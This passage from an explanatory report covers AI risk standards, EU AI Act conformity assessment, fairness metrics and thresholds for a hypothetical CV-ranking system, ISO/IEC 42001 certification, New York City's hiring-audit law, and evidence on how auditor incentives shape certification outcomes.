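Another problem is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations choose controls from a list. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a standard supporting the Act may not leave such arbitrary decisions to the provider. Calling the choice arbitrary is a little harsh, since organisations must justify the controls they leave out. But they judge that justification against their own risk assessment, and the Act's requirements apply whatever that assessment concludes.

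The standard is therefore outside the harmonisation process and gives no presumption of conformity. Adopting it as a European standard would not change this. CEN and CENELEC put it out to enquiry for adoption until February 2026, but ETUC notes that they do not intend it to be harmonised under the Act.

The draft of EN 18286 has an annex matching the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that has already implemented the international standard can see which of its procedures it might reuse.

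### The American framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its free, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups the work under four headings. The ranking company would assign responsibilities and set policies ("govern"), identify who uses the system and whom it affects ("map"), test it ("measure"), and decide which risks to deal with first ("manage").

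These steps overlap with the European drafts, so a company could use the framework to organise much of the work the drafts require. But following the framework does not give a presumption of conformity in the EU. NIST also publishes profiles that apply the framework to particular technologies, including one from July 2024 on generative AI. That profile would be useful if the ranking company added a language model to summarise CVs, because it covers the risk that such models invent facts.

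NIST's voluntary American framework explicitly leaves it to organisations and regulators to decide how much risk to tolerate. The draft European standard leaves the decision to them too.

### Which metric, and what threshold?

Even a simple word like "accuracy" can mislead. Of the 400 people who applied for the post, 60 are qualified. If accuracy means the share of applicants that the software classifies correctly, a program that rejects everyone is 85% accurate and would pass a test with a threshold of 80%. If the test instead measured the share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist, the program would score zero.

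Fairness is harder still, because two sensible measures can disagree about a ranking that works fairly well. Suppose the system makes some mistakes and produces this shortlist:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 20 |
| People on the shortlist | 40 | 20 |
| Qualified people on the shortlist | 32 | 16 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 20% | 10% |
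| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 80% | 80% |

The equal opportunity measure compares only qualified applicants. Qualified men and women have the same 80% chance of reaching the shortlist, so the ranking gets a perfect result. Demographic parity compares all applicants, and on this measure women are shortlisted at half the rate of men. The ranking therefore fails a rule of thumb that US federal agencies have used since 1978, under which they generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

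Both calculations are correct. Equal opportunity depends on the company's data about who is qualified, which may reflect past discrimination. Demographic parity doesn't use that data, but it counts every difference in selection rates as a problem, even if more of the men really are qualified.

Agreeing on a measure still leaves the threshold to be chosen. Suppose an update shortlists 34 of the 40 qualified men (85%) and 14 of the 20 qualified women (70%). The 15-percentage-point gap would pass a limit of 20 points but fail a limit of 10. A test could also use the ratio between the rates. The women's rate is 82% of the men's, so the update would pass a four-fifths test.

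The amount of data also matters. Three more women on the shortlist would have closed the gap, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. If the percentages were the same with ten times as many applicants, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A useful threshold therefore needs a rule about how many people to test the system on.

It is not yet clear how far European standards will settle this. JTC 21's draft on bias, prEN 18283, will contain measures and requirements, and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) page dates the German edition of the draft to November 2026. The draft's scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording is worrying if it means that a company's own specification determines what counts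 as bias. A company that specified equal opportunity could then treat the unequal selection rates in the table as intended. Discrimination law would still apply to the employer.

### Should a standard set the number?

JTC 21 has a good case for leaving thresholds open, because it is writing standards for every sector. A limit that suits 400 applicants for an office job would make little sense for 12 applicants for a surgeon's post, where one person changes the overall selection rate by about eight percentage points. Mistakes also vary in severity, from denying someone an interview to failing to detect a cancer.

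European discrimination law does not use a single number either. If a practice puts women at a particular disadvantage, an employer can defend it by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary, so a court has to look at the circumstances. If a standard set a pass mark, companies might wrongly treat meeting it as proof that their software is lawful. Another objection is that setting the mark is a political choice, which a private committee should not make.

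But if the committee leaves the choice open, it falls to the provider, which wants to sell its product. The ranking company could calculate both measures, advertise the 80% for each sex and leave out the difference in selection rates. A rival could do the reverse, so employers could not compare the two products. An inspector could check that each company had a threshold and met it, but would have little basis for objecting to a lax one.

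Supporters of open thresholds can point to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which also requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. Many device makers, however, have to convince a notified body that their choices are sound. The ranking company can assess itself, so there may be no outsider to challenge its criteria before the system goes on sale.

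The Act limits the provider's freedom somewhat, though a provider can still choose an easy target in advance. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider may not choose the most flattering metric after seeing the results. The instructions for use must also state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups.

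A standard for recruitment software could close much of this gap without setting a universal pass mark. It could prescribe the same few measures for every product, set a minimum number of test applicants and require companies to report all the results. An employer could then see that one system misses 20% of qualified women and another 30%, and an authority or court could decide whether either figure is too high. JTC 21's general standards cannot easily go into this detail, because the same text has to work for recruitment, policing and power grids.

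## What does an AI certificate show?

An AI certificate shows that an assessor checked something against a set of requirements and found that it met them. Often the assessor checked a company's way of working, not the product it sells. If the maker of the ranking system shows an employer a certificate, the employer still has to find out what the assessor checked, against which requirements, and how long ago.

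### The chain behind a certificate

Most employers can't judge a certifier any better than they can judge the software, so they rely on a chain of organisations. The certifier, usually a private firm, sends auditors to check the company against a standard. After issuing the certificate, it returns for surveillance visits and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the standard. An accreditation body checks the certifier by reading its files and watching its auditors at work.

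A company chooses and pays its own certifier, which is a weakness because a strict certifier risks losing customers to a lenient one. Accreditation is meant to counter this, since a certifier that passes everybody could lose it. For the same reason, each EU country has only one accreditation body, a non-profit with public authority, so certifiers can't look for a more lenient one at home. Unaccredited firms can also sell certificates, so an employer should first check that the certifier is accredited.

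Accreditation also covers only particular kinds of work. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) draws the main distinction between certifiers of management systems, which follow the standard ISO/IEC 17021-1, and certifiers of products, which follow ISO/IEC 17065. A firm with only the first kind of accreditation has shown that it can audit an organisation, but not that it can assess a technical system. It could competently examine how the ranking company trains its staff and records its decisions without knowing whether the ranking is any good.

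### The AI Act's two routes

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, either the provider assesses a high-risk system itself or a notified body does.

The Act calls the first route internal control. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces its steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that its development process and monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. No outside body takes part, and the process produces no certificate.

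On the second route, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, then keeps the management system under surveillance, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. It can ask for the training and test data and, as a last resort, the trained model. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must "itself directly carry out adequate tests", a duty that the British certifier BSI (2026) wants the EU to protect when simplifying the rules. A system that passes gets a certificate, and the notified body's identification number appears next to the CE marking, so a buyer can tell which route was used.

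How a system is assessed depends on its type. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the rules for the AI Act's listed high-risk uses, and the European Union rewrote the rules for regulated products in July 2026.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
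| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| All other listed uses, including recruitment, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
| AI in machinery | Whoever the machinery law requires; the Commission still has to add AI requirements to that law |

If a system falls under both a product law and the list of uses, the product law takes precedence. A public supervisory authority replaces the notified body for biometric systems to be used by police, immigration or asylum authorities.

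At present, a provider of face recognition would have to go to a notified body, because there are no cited standards for accuracy or human oversight that it could apply. The ranking company, by contrast, has to assess itself, and the Act offers it no notified-body route even if it would like one to reassure customers.

The reason given in the Act's preamble for this light treatment is that existing certifiers mostly have experience of product safety, where the risks are different. The limit on outside assessment applies "at least in an initial phase", and the Commission can later extend the notified-body route to recruitment and the other uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

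For regulated products, the final text of the 2026 amendment requires assessors to examine both the AI and the manufacturer's quality management system, and adds surveillance of that system. Jacobs and colleagues had pointed out that some product laws let an assessor examine a device without looking at how its manufacturer manages quality. They also warned that the Commission's proposed fix would, in some cases, let an assessor examine the organisation without examining the AI.

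Another gap concerns AI in custom-made medical devices. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. The law on medical devices exempts most custom-made devices from that assessment, even in the higher risk classes. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that none of the Act's high-risk requirements apply to AI in these exempt devices, and they call this a failure of legislative design. They work for the German accreditation body, which has an institutional interest in outside assessment, but the gap follows from the wording of the law.

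### How many notified bodies are there?

There may be no notified bodies designated under the AI Act yet. After the EU's institutions agreed on the 2026 amendment, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote that designation could begin only once the EU and the member states had adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. By 17 June 2026, only nine countries had named both their market surveillance authorities and their notifying authorities, which designate notified bodies, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act's implementation.

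If Team-NB is right, there will be about a year and a half for authorities to designate assessors and for those assessors to examine products before the rules for medical devices apply in August 2028. Team-NB expects bottlenecks and even "a failed implementation". Its members would do this work and want more time for it, so its forecast may be too pessimistic. The rules for biometric systems apply from December 2027, so providers of those systems have even less time.

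As a transitional measure, the amendment lets a notified body that already works under a product law assess the AI in the products that law covers, provided that an authority has checked the body's independence and competence against certain of the AI Act's criteria. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028. This measure doesn't help with face recognition, because there is no older product law under which notified bodies already assess it.

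Each designation will also cover only specific types of AI. The amendment added a list of codes, and a notified body must state which ones it is applying for. To assess a face recognition system, a body would probably need one code for remote biometric identification and another for machine learning on images and video. The list also includes a code for emerging technologies, including "Agentic AI". The codes should stop a firm that knows only medical scanners from certifying a speech system, but they also mean that fewer of an already small number of assessors can assess any given system.

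The Commission's AI Office is responsible for outside assessments of high-risk systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and of those that are part of very large online platforms. It will delegate the assessments to notified bodies, which the provider will pay.

### An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from start to finish

Since the ranking company can't get a certificate under the Act, it might seek one under ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary standard for AI management systems.

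The company first writes a scope statement, which defines what the audit and certificate cover. The scope could be all of the company's AI work, or only the development of the ranking product at its Dublin office. If the statement leaves out a second product that scores video interviews, the auditors won't examine that product, and the certificate will still be valid.

The auditors normally come twice. On the first visit they read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. On the second they look for evidence that people follow the procedures. Suppose the company's rules require a fairness test before every update, and it released 40 updates last year. The auditors might pick eight and ask for the test records. If two are missing, the company has to explain why and correct the problem. If all eight are there, the company passes on this point, even if every record shows that the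 system overlooks 30% of qualified women. The auditors might ask whether somebody with the right authority accepted that figure, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't contain a limit for them to apply.

Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to certify. Salesforce's certificates run for three years, with a surveillance audit every year, followed by a renewal audit, according to the *ISO 42001:2023* page where the software company publishes them. The surveillance audits are shorter, and each covers only part of the system.

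The auditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI to the general ones for certifiers of management systems. It covers what the audit team has to know about AI and how much time an audit needs. Knowledge of AI matters because an auditor who has spent twenty years on factory quality systems may not notice that a company tested its model on its training data. But ISO/IEC 42006 was published only in July 2025, a year and a half after the standard it supports, so the first certificates were issued before it came out.

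Anthropic, the American laboratory that develops the Claude models, holds one of those early certificates. Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January that it had received accredited certification for its AI management system. Schellman Compliance issued the certificate, according to Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance*. The Cloud Security Alliance has listed the certification in a public register since October 2025 (*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025).

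The certification covers the company's policies and processes for designing, developing and deploying AI, and its framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. This is useful because an outsider has checked that the framework exists and that people use it. The certification doesn't cover any measured property of Claude, such as how often the model invents facts or how easily someone can talk it into helping with a crime. It also isn't tied to a particular model, so Anthropic can replace every model it sells while the certificate remains valid. If the ranking company used Claude to summarise CVs, it could learn something about its supplier from the certificate, but nothing about the accuracy of the summaries.

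Anthropic fairly describes the certification as "independent validation" of its framework, but the announcement's headline, with the phrase "for responsible AI", suggests something broader. ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, is more careful and says in a footnote to its own announcement that the scope "is limited to" the management system supporting its AI, including tools that use other companies' models. A buyer shouldn't assume that the auditors examined how those companies trained their models.

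### Schemes that examine the system itself

Schemes that assess a particular AI system differ considerably in how much they test and in what the applicant receives.

IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs a certification scheme called CertifAIEd, with criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An IEEE-authorised assessor works out with the company seeking certification which criteria matter for its product. The assessor then examines evidence such as design documents, policies and test reports, and a separate certifier reviews the findings. A successful product may carry IEEE's mark. For the ranking system, this would be closer to what the employer wants than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the assessor would look at the product itself and its effects on job applicants. However, the evidence still comes largely from the company, and the mark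 doesn't provide an error rate.

Singapore's AI Verify involves more measurement but issues no certificate. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it in 2022 and released the software for anyone to use a year later. A company runs the software on its own model, in its own offices, to test fairness, robustness and how far the model's outputs can be explained. It also answers a checklist about its processes, based on eleven principles. The company then receives a report it can show to customers. AI Verify sets no pass mark, and the authority does not promise that a tested system is free of bias. The original tests suit models that sort or score things, such as the ranking system, and a companion toolkit called Moonshot tests language models.

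A report with numbers is more useful to an expert buyer than a mark. But the ranking company would choose the test data and the fairness measure, and outsiders might not check either choice. If the company tested the system only on applications for office jobs, a hospital could read an honest report and still learn little about how the system ranks nurses.

In Germany, Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for applied AI, published a detailed assessment catalogue in 2021 as part of a project on certifying AI. The project's partners include the Federal Office for Information Security. The catalogue covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. For each area, the developer rates the risk. Where the risk is more than low, the developer sets measurable targets, documents what it has done to reach them, and argues that the remaining risk is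 acceptable. An assessor can then challenge that argument. The assessment ends with a review of conflicts between areas, such as when collecting data on applicants' ethnicity would help with fairness but harm privacy.

Assessors use the catalogue to build a reasoned case for one system in one use, so it doesn't need a target that fits every sector. But this means two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same system. The catalogue is only a method for assessment, so certification would require a scheme built around it, with accredited assessors and rules for passing.

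International and European committees are still working on common rules for such schemes. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, listed two standards as under development in July 2026: ISO/IEC 42007, on how to develop assessment schemes for AI systems, and prEN 18285, a European framework for assessing AI. Until these are ready, buyers will have trouble comparing the results of different schemes.

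### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a certifier does test the product. The ranking company claims its software reliably finds a required qualification, such as a nursing licence, anywhere in a CV. The certifier draws 300 CVs at random from real applications by licensed nurses, and the software finds the licence every time.

If the software passes 300 trials without a failure, the tester can reasonably conclude that its failure rate is below 1%, but not that it never fails. If it overlooks the licence with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is even lower.

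Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the general rule. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

The bound is weaker for small groups. If 30 of the 300 CVs came from nurses with foreign licences, and the software made no mistakes on them, the test supports only "below 10%" for this group, because 3/30 is 10%. The tester would need 300 CVs from these nurses, all handled without a mistake, to support "below 1%", and 3,000 to support "below 0.1%". The same numbers apply to every other group the company wants to make the claim about. This is one reason to be suspicious of a certificate that states very low error rates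 for everyone.

If employers use the software on 100,000 nurses' applications a year, a failure rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 overlooked licences.

The calculation also depends on conditions that are easy to break:

- The trials have to be independent. If the tester makes 300 CVs by changing the names on 30 templates, and the software's mistakes depend on the layout, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than to 300.
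- The CVs have to resemble those the software will meet. A random sample from one hospital says little about another hospital with very different applicants.
- The company mustn't get to try again until it passes. If 20 companies all had software with a 1% failure rate, about one of them would get through 300 trials without a mistake. A single company that took 20 fresh tests and published the best result would have much the same luck.
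- Somebody has to be able to recognise a failure. That is easy with a licence, which is either in the CV or not. It is much harder with a judgement such as who is the better candidate, because the assessor would first need to know the right answer.

A test with some failures can still be informative. One overlooked licence in 300 would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%. Mistakes are common in the ranking itself, so there the certifier would estimate an error rate with a margin of uncertainty instead of looking for a test with no failures.

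### When the system or its users change

A test result describes one version of the software on one population. The result can become wrong even if nobody touches the software.

Suppose the software overlooks 5% of foreign licences and no domestic ones. The tester's sample included only 30 foreign licences, so the tester had about a one-in-five chance of seeing no mistakes. Across the tested population, where a tenth of the nurses had foreign licences, the failure rate is 0.5%, and the claim of "below 1%" is true. If the company then sells the software to a hospital where half the applicants have foreign licences, the failure rate there is 2.5%, which is above the claimed limit.

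Data can change too, for instance when a licensing authority redesigns its documents or applicants start writing their CVs with AI. Changes to the model are more obvious but no easier to deal with. Strictly, the 300 clean trials are evidence only about the old version, and an update that makes the software better at ranking engineers could make it worse at reading nursing licences. The company can run the same 300 CVs again, which takes little effort and will catch some new faults. But if its developers have seen those CVs, they may have fixed the software for just those cases, so a certifier would want new ones.

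The AI Act addresses this with a rule about "substantial modification". A provider must repeat the conformity assessment if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if it makes a change that the first assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation don't count as substantial. The ranking company could therefore avoid twelve assessments a year by documenting in advance that its model will retrain every month on new applications, within stated limits.

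This is sensible, since a full assessment every month would discourage companies from fixing faults. Its value depends on how tight the stated limits are. An inspector could check a commitment to withdraw any version that misses more than 20% of qualified applicants of either sex, but not a statement that "the model will continue to improve". On the internal-control route, the company both sets these limits and judges whether it has kept to them.

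The hospital with many foreign nurses falls outside the rule, because a new customer is not a modification. In such cases the Act relies on the provider to monitor the system after sale. On the notified-body route, the notified body checks that this monitoring works. It must also reassess the system when the certificate expires, after at most four years for listed uses such as biometrics and five for regulated products. Internal control includes no such follow-up. Jacobs and colleagues object that a one-time check is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict. Public authorities can still investigate a self-assessed system, but only if they suspect a problem or happen to choose that company.

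An auditor returns every year to a company that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The auditor would ask whether the company followed its own procedure for updates and new customers, but would be unlikely to test the software on any CVs. An employer checking whether an old test result still holds should ask for the version tested, the test date and the make-up of the test population, and compare them with its own software and applicants.

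## Have audits and certificates worked where they were tried?

Audits have worked best where auditors were independent of the companies they audited and someone checked their results. The clearest case comes from pollution control in India. The evidence on AI is newer and comes mostly from New York City, which in July 2023 became the first place in the world to require employers to have commercial hiring software audited for bias. Few employers there have published an audit, and nobody can tell how many of the others were required to.

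### What New York City requires

If a New York employer uses the ranking system, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an independent auditor to have tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the system at least ten business days before using it. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts separately.

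The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. In the earlier example, the system shortlisted 20% of the men and 10% of the women, so the women's ratio is 0.5, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. But the law sets no minimum. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law also imposes no duty to act on a disparity. The employer could publish the 0.5 and keep using the software, at the risk of a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

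The law relies on publicity instead. Applicants are supposed to avoid employers with poor results, which should push employers to buy fairer software.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a keen job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

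The share of these employers that were breaking the law may be lower than 95%. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and some of those companies may not use such software. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers send only to applicants.

The larger problem is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy identical ranking software and have different duties. An employer that invites whoever scores highest needs an audit, but one with a written policy that the score counts for 30% of the decision, experience for 35% and a cover letter for 35% does not.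 An outsider can't see the policy or whether recruiters follow it instead of starting at the top of the list.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer that has posted nothing may have no such software, may have software that the law doesn't cover, or may be breaking the law, and the public can't tell which. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped for jobs in New York.

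Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. Auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Fines for a year of daily violations would total at most $547,500, and a published ratio of 0.5 could help an applicant win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise the employer to risk the fine.

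The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that level. The researchers can't prove that employers withheld the bad audits. They also can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because they see only the employers that chose to publish.

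### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the documents more closely in *Auditing the Audits*. The city keeps no central collection, so they spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had posted one. The researchers assessed the quality of the audits but did not run any hiring software.

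In this larger set, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the nine in 386, because the two studies count different things. A full audit under the city's rules can contain 23 ratios, and it counts toward the 53% if even one of them is below 0.8.

Missing data is a more serious weakness. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose the software selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected every one, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits and found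 that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

The rules also allow a measure that can miss the problem altogether. For software that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and recruiters read only the 60 applications with the highest scores. If 100 men and 100 women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if 40 of the top 60 are men.

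An employer without enough real data may use test data, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results gave no information about the software. Employers may also use data pooled from other companies, so readers cannot always tell whether an audit includes any of the employer's own applicants.

Some of this is careless work, but the rules also give auditors a lot of discretion. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the auditor decides how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't specify whether to audit only the software or the whole hiring process. An auditor who looks only at the software's ranking would not notice if recruiters skipped every candidate with a foreign-sounding name.

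Auditors have complaints too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building a tool for their auditing firm, Eticas, that runs the required tests automatically. They ran into problems with the reliability of the data, the groups covered and the impact ratio itself. They tested whether a company can automate compliance with the law, not whether compliance makes hiring fairer.

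### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the first two years of enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

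The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published none.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including using the city's technical experts and asking companies to demonstrate their software. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

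It is unclear whether the law lets the department investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that it does not, whereas Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the law allows proactive enforcement. The text lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations and does not require a complaint first, but it does not specify how the city should discover violations.

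Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. The city's *Local Law 25* also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. More inspectors would help catch bad audits, but an employer could still avoid the law by giving the score slightly less weight.

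### Who chooses and pays the auditor

New York bars auditors from working for the employer or the software company, or having a financial interest in either. But the employer still hires the auditor, just as a company hires its own certifier. Two older schemes give an idea of how much it matters who hires the auditor.

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* compared more than 500,000 popular sites with and without the seal, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots tested websites for safety. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of sites with the seal as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest, according to Edelman's summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so it was not just because shops are riskier than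 simple information pages.

The explanation is adverse selection: the worst sites have the most to gain from a seal. A well-known shop hardly needs one, but a dubious site can use it to benefit from the reputation of the honest sites that display it. A strict certifier would reject the dubious site, but Edelman (2006) pointed out that certifiers are unlikely to be strict when they are paid for each seal and get nothing for rejecting an applicant.

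TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true even if the seal attracted untrustworthy sites. TRUSTe's better point was that its standards concerned privacy, since a site can honour its privacy policy and still be unsafe in other ways. But visitors probably didn't make that distinction. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

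The TRUSTe comparison can't show what would have happened if TRUSTe had been paid differently, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a different way of paying auditors. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

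Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, presumably because the regulator could now see which plants were exceeding the limit and had the power to punish them.

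This is the strongest evidence available here because plants were randomly assigned to each kind of audit, so better plants could not choose the stricter auditors. But the changes were introduced together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeat measurements. Copying only the cheapest part would therefore be risky.

### A certified factory and a fraudulent product

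Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, was a French maker of breast implants. EU law required a notified body to approve its quality system, and PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. PIP's documents described implants filled with medical-grade silicone, but for years it filled most of them with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced each one, so staff could hide the evidence. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. By the time French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, surgeons had put PIP implants into roughly 300,000 women around the world.

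TÜV Rheinland had approved a quality system that, as documented, would have produced a sound implant. A laboratory test of a few implants bought from a hospital could have shown that the implants actually sold were different.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued the certifier. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. It had to take all necessary steps only if it had evidence that a device might not comply. That rule gave certifiers little reason to look for such evidence. The Court left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

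In 2017, the EU adopted a new regulation on medical devices that required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

### Do better companies simply choose to certify?

PIP committed deliberate fraud, which most companies with a certified quality system do not. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted the quality management standard ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards, and those that survived grew more. Their total injury costs did not fall.

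Matching makes the comparison fairer, because a large electronics company is no longer compared with a small bakery. But researchers can match companies only on what they can measure. An ambitious manager might both seek a certificate and win new customers, in which case the company would have grown without ISO 9001. The bias was the opposite with TRUSTe, because its seal attracted worse sites. A simple comparison can therefore make a certificate look better or worse than it is, depending on who seeks it.

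Even if ISO 9001 did cause the growth, the products may not have improved. Many large buyers insist on the certificate, so a company can win orders by having one. Those orders benefit the company and its workers, but higher sales for the software company do not help an applicant whom the ranking system has wrongly rejected.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The findings about incentives probably apply best to AI audits. An auditor who needs repeat business has the same reason to be lenient when checking a ranking system as when checking a factory chimney. The size of the effect may differ, since larger auditing firms with an accreditation to lose might resist pressure better than the auditors in Gujarat did. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI audits.

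AI audits should in some ways be easier to repeat than emissions audits. A plant's emissions change from hour to hour, but a second auditor can run the same version of the ranking system on the same applications and should get almost the same result. This would quickly catch false calculations and made-up scores, but not a poor choice of applicants or fairness measure, because the second auditor would repeat that choice.

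Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution and a regulator that could enforce it. New York has no limit for impact ratios, so even if an audit honestly reported that a system was biased, it would be up to the employer, or an applicant who sued, to act on the result.

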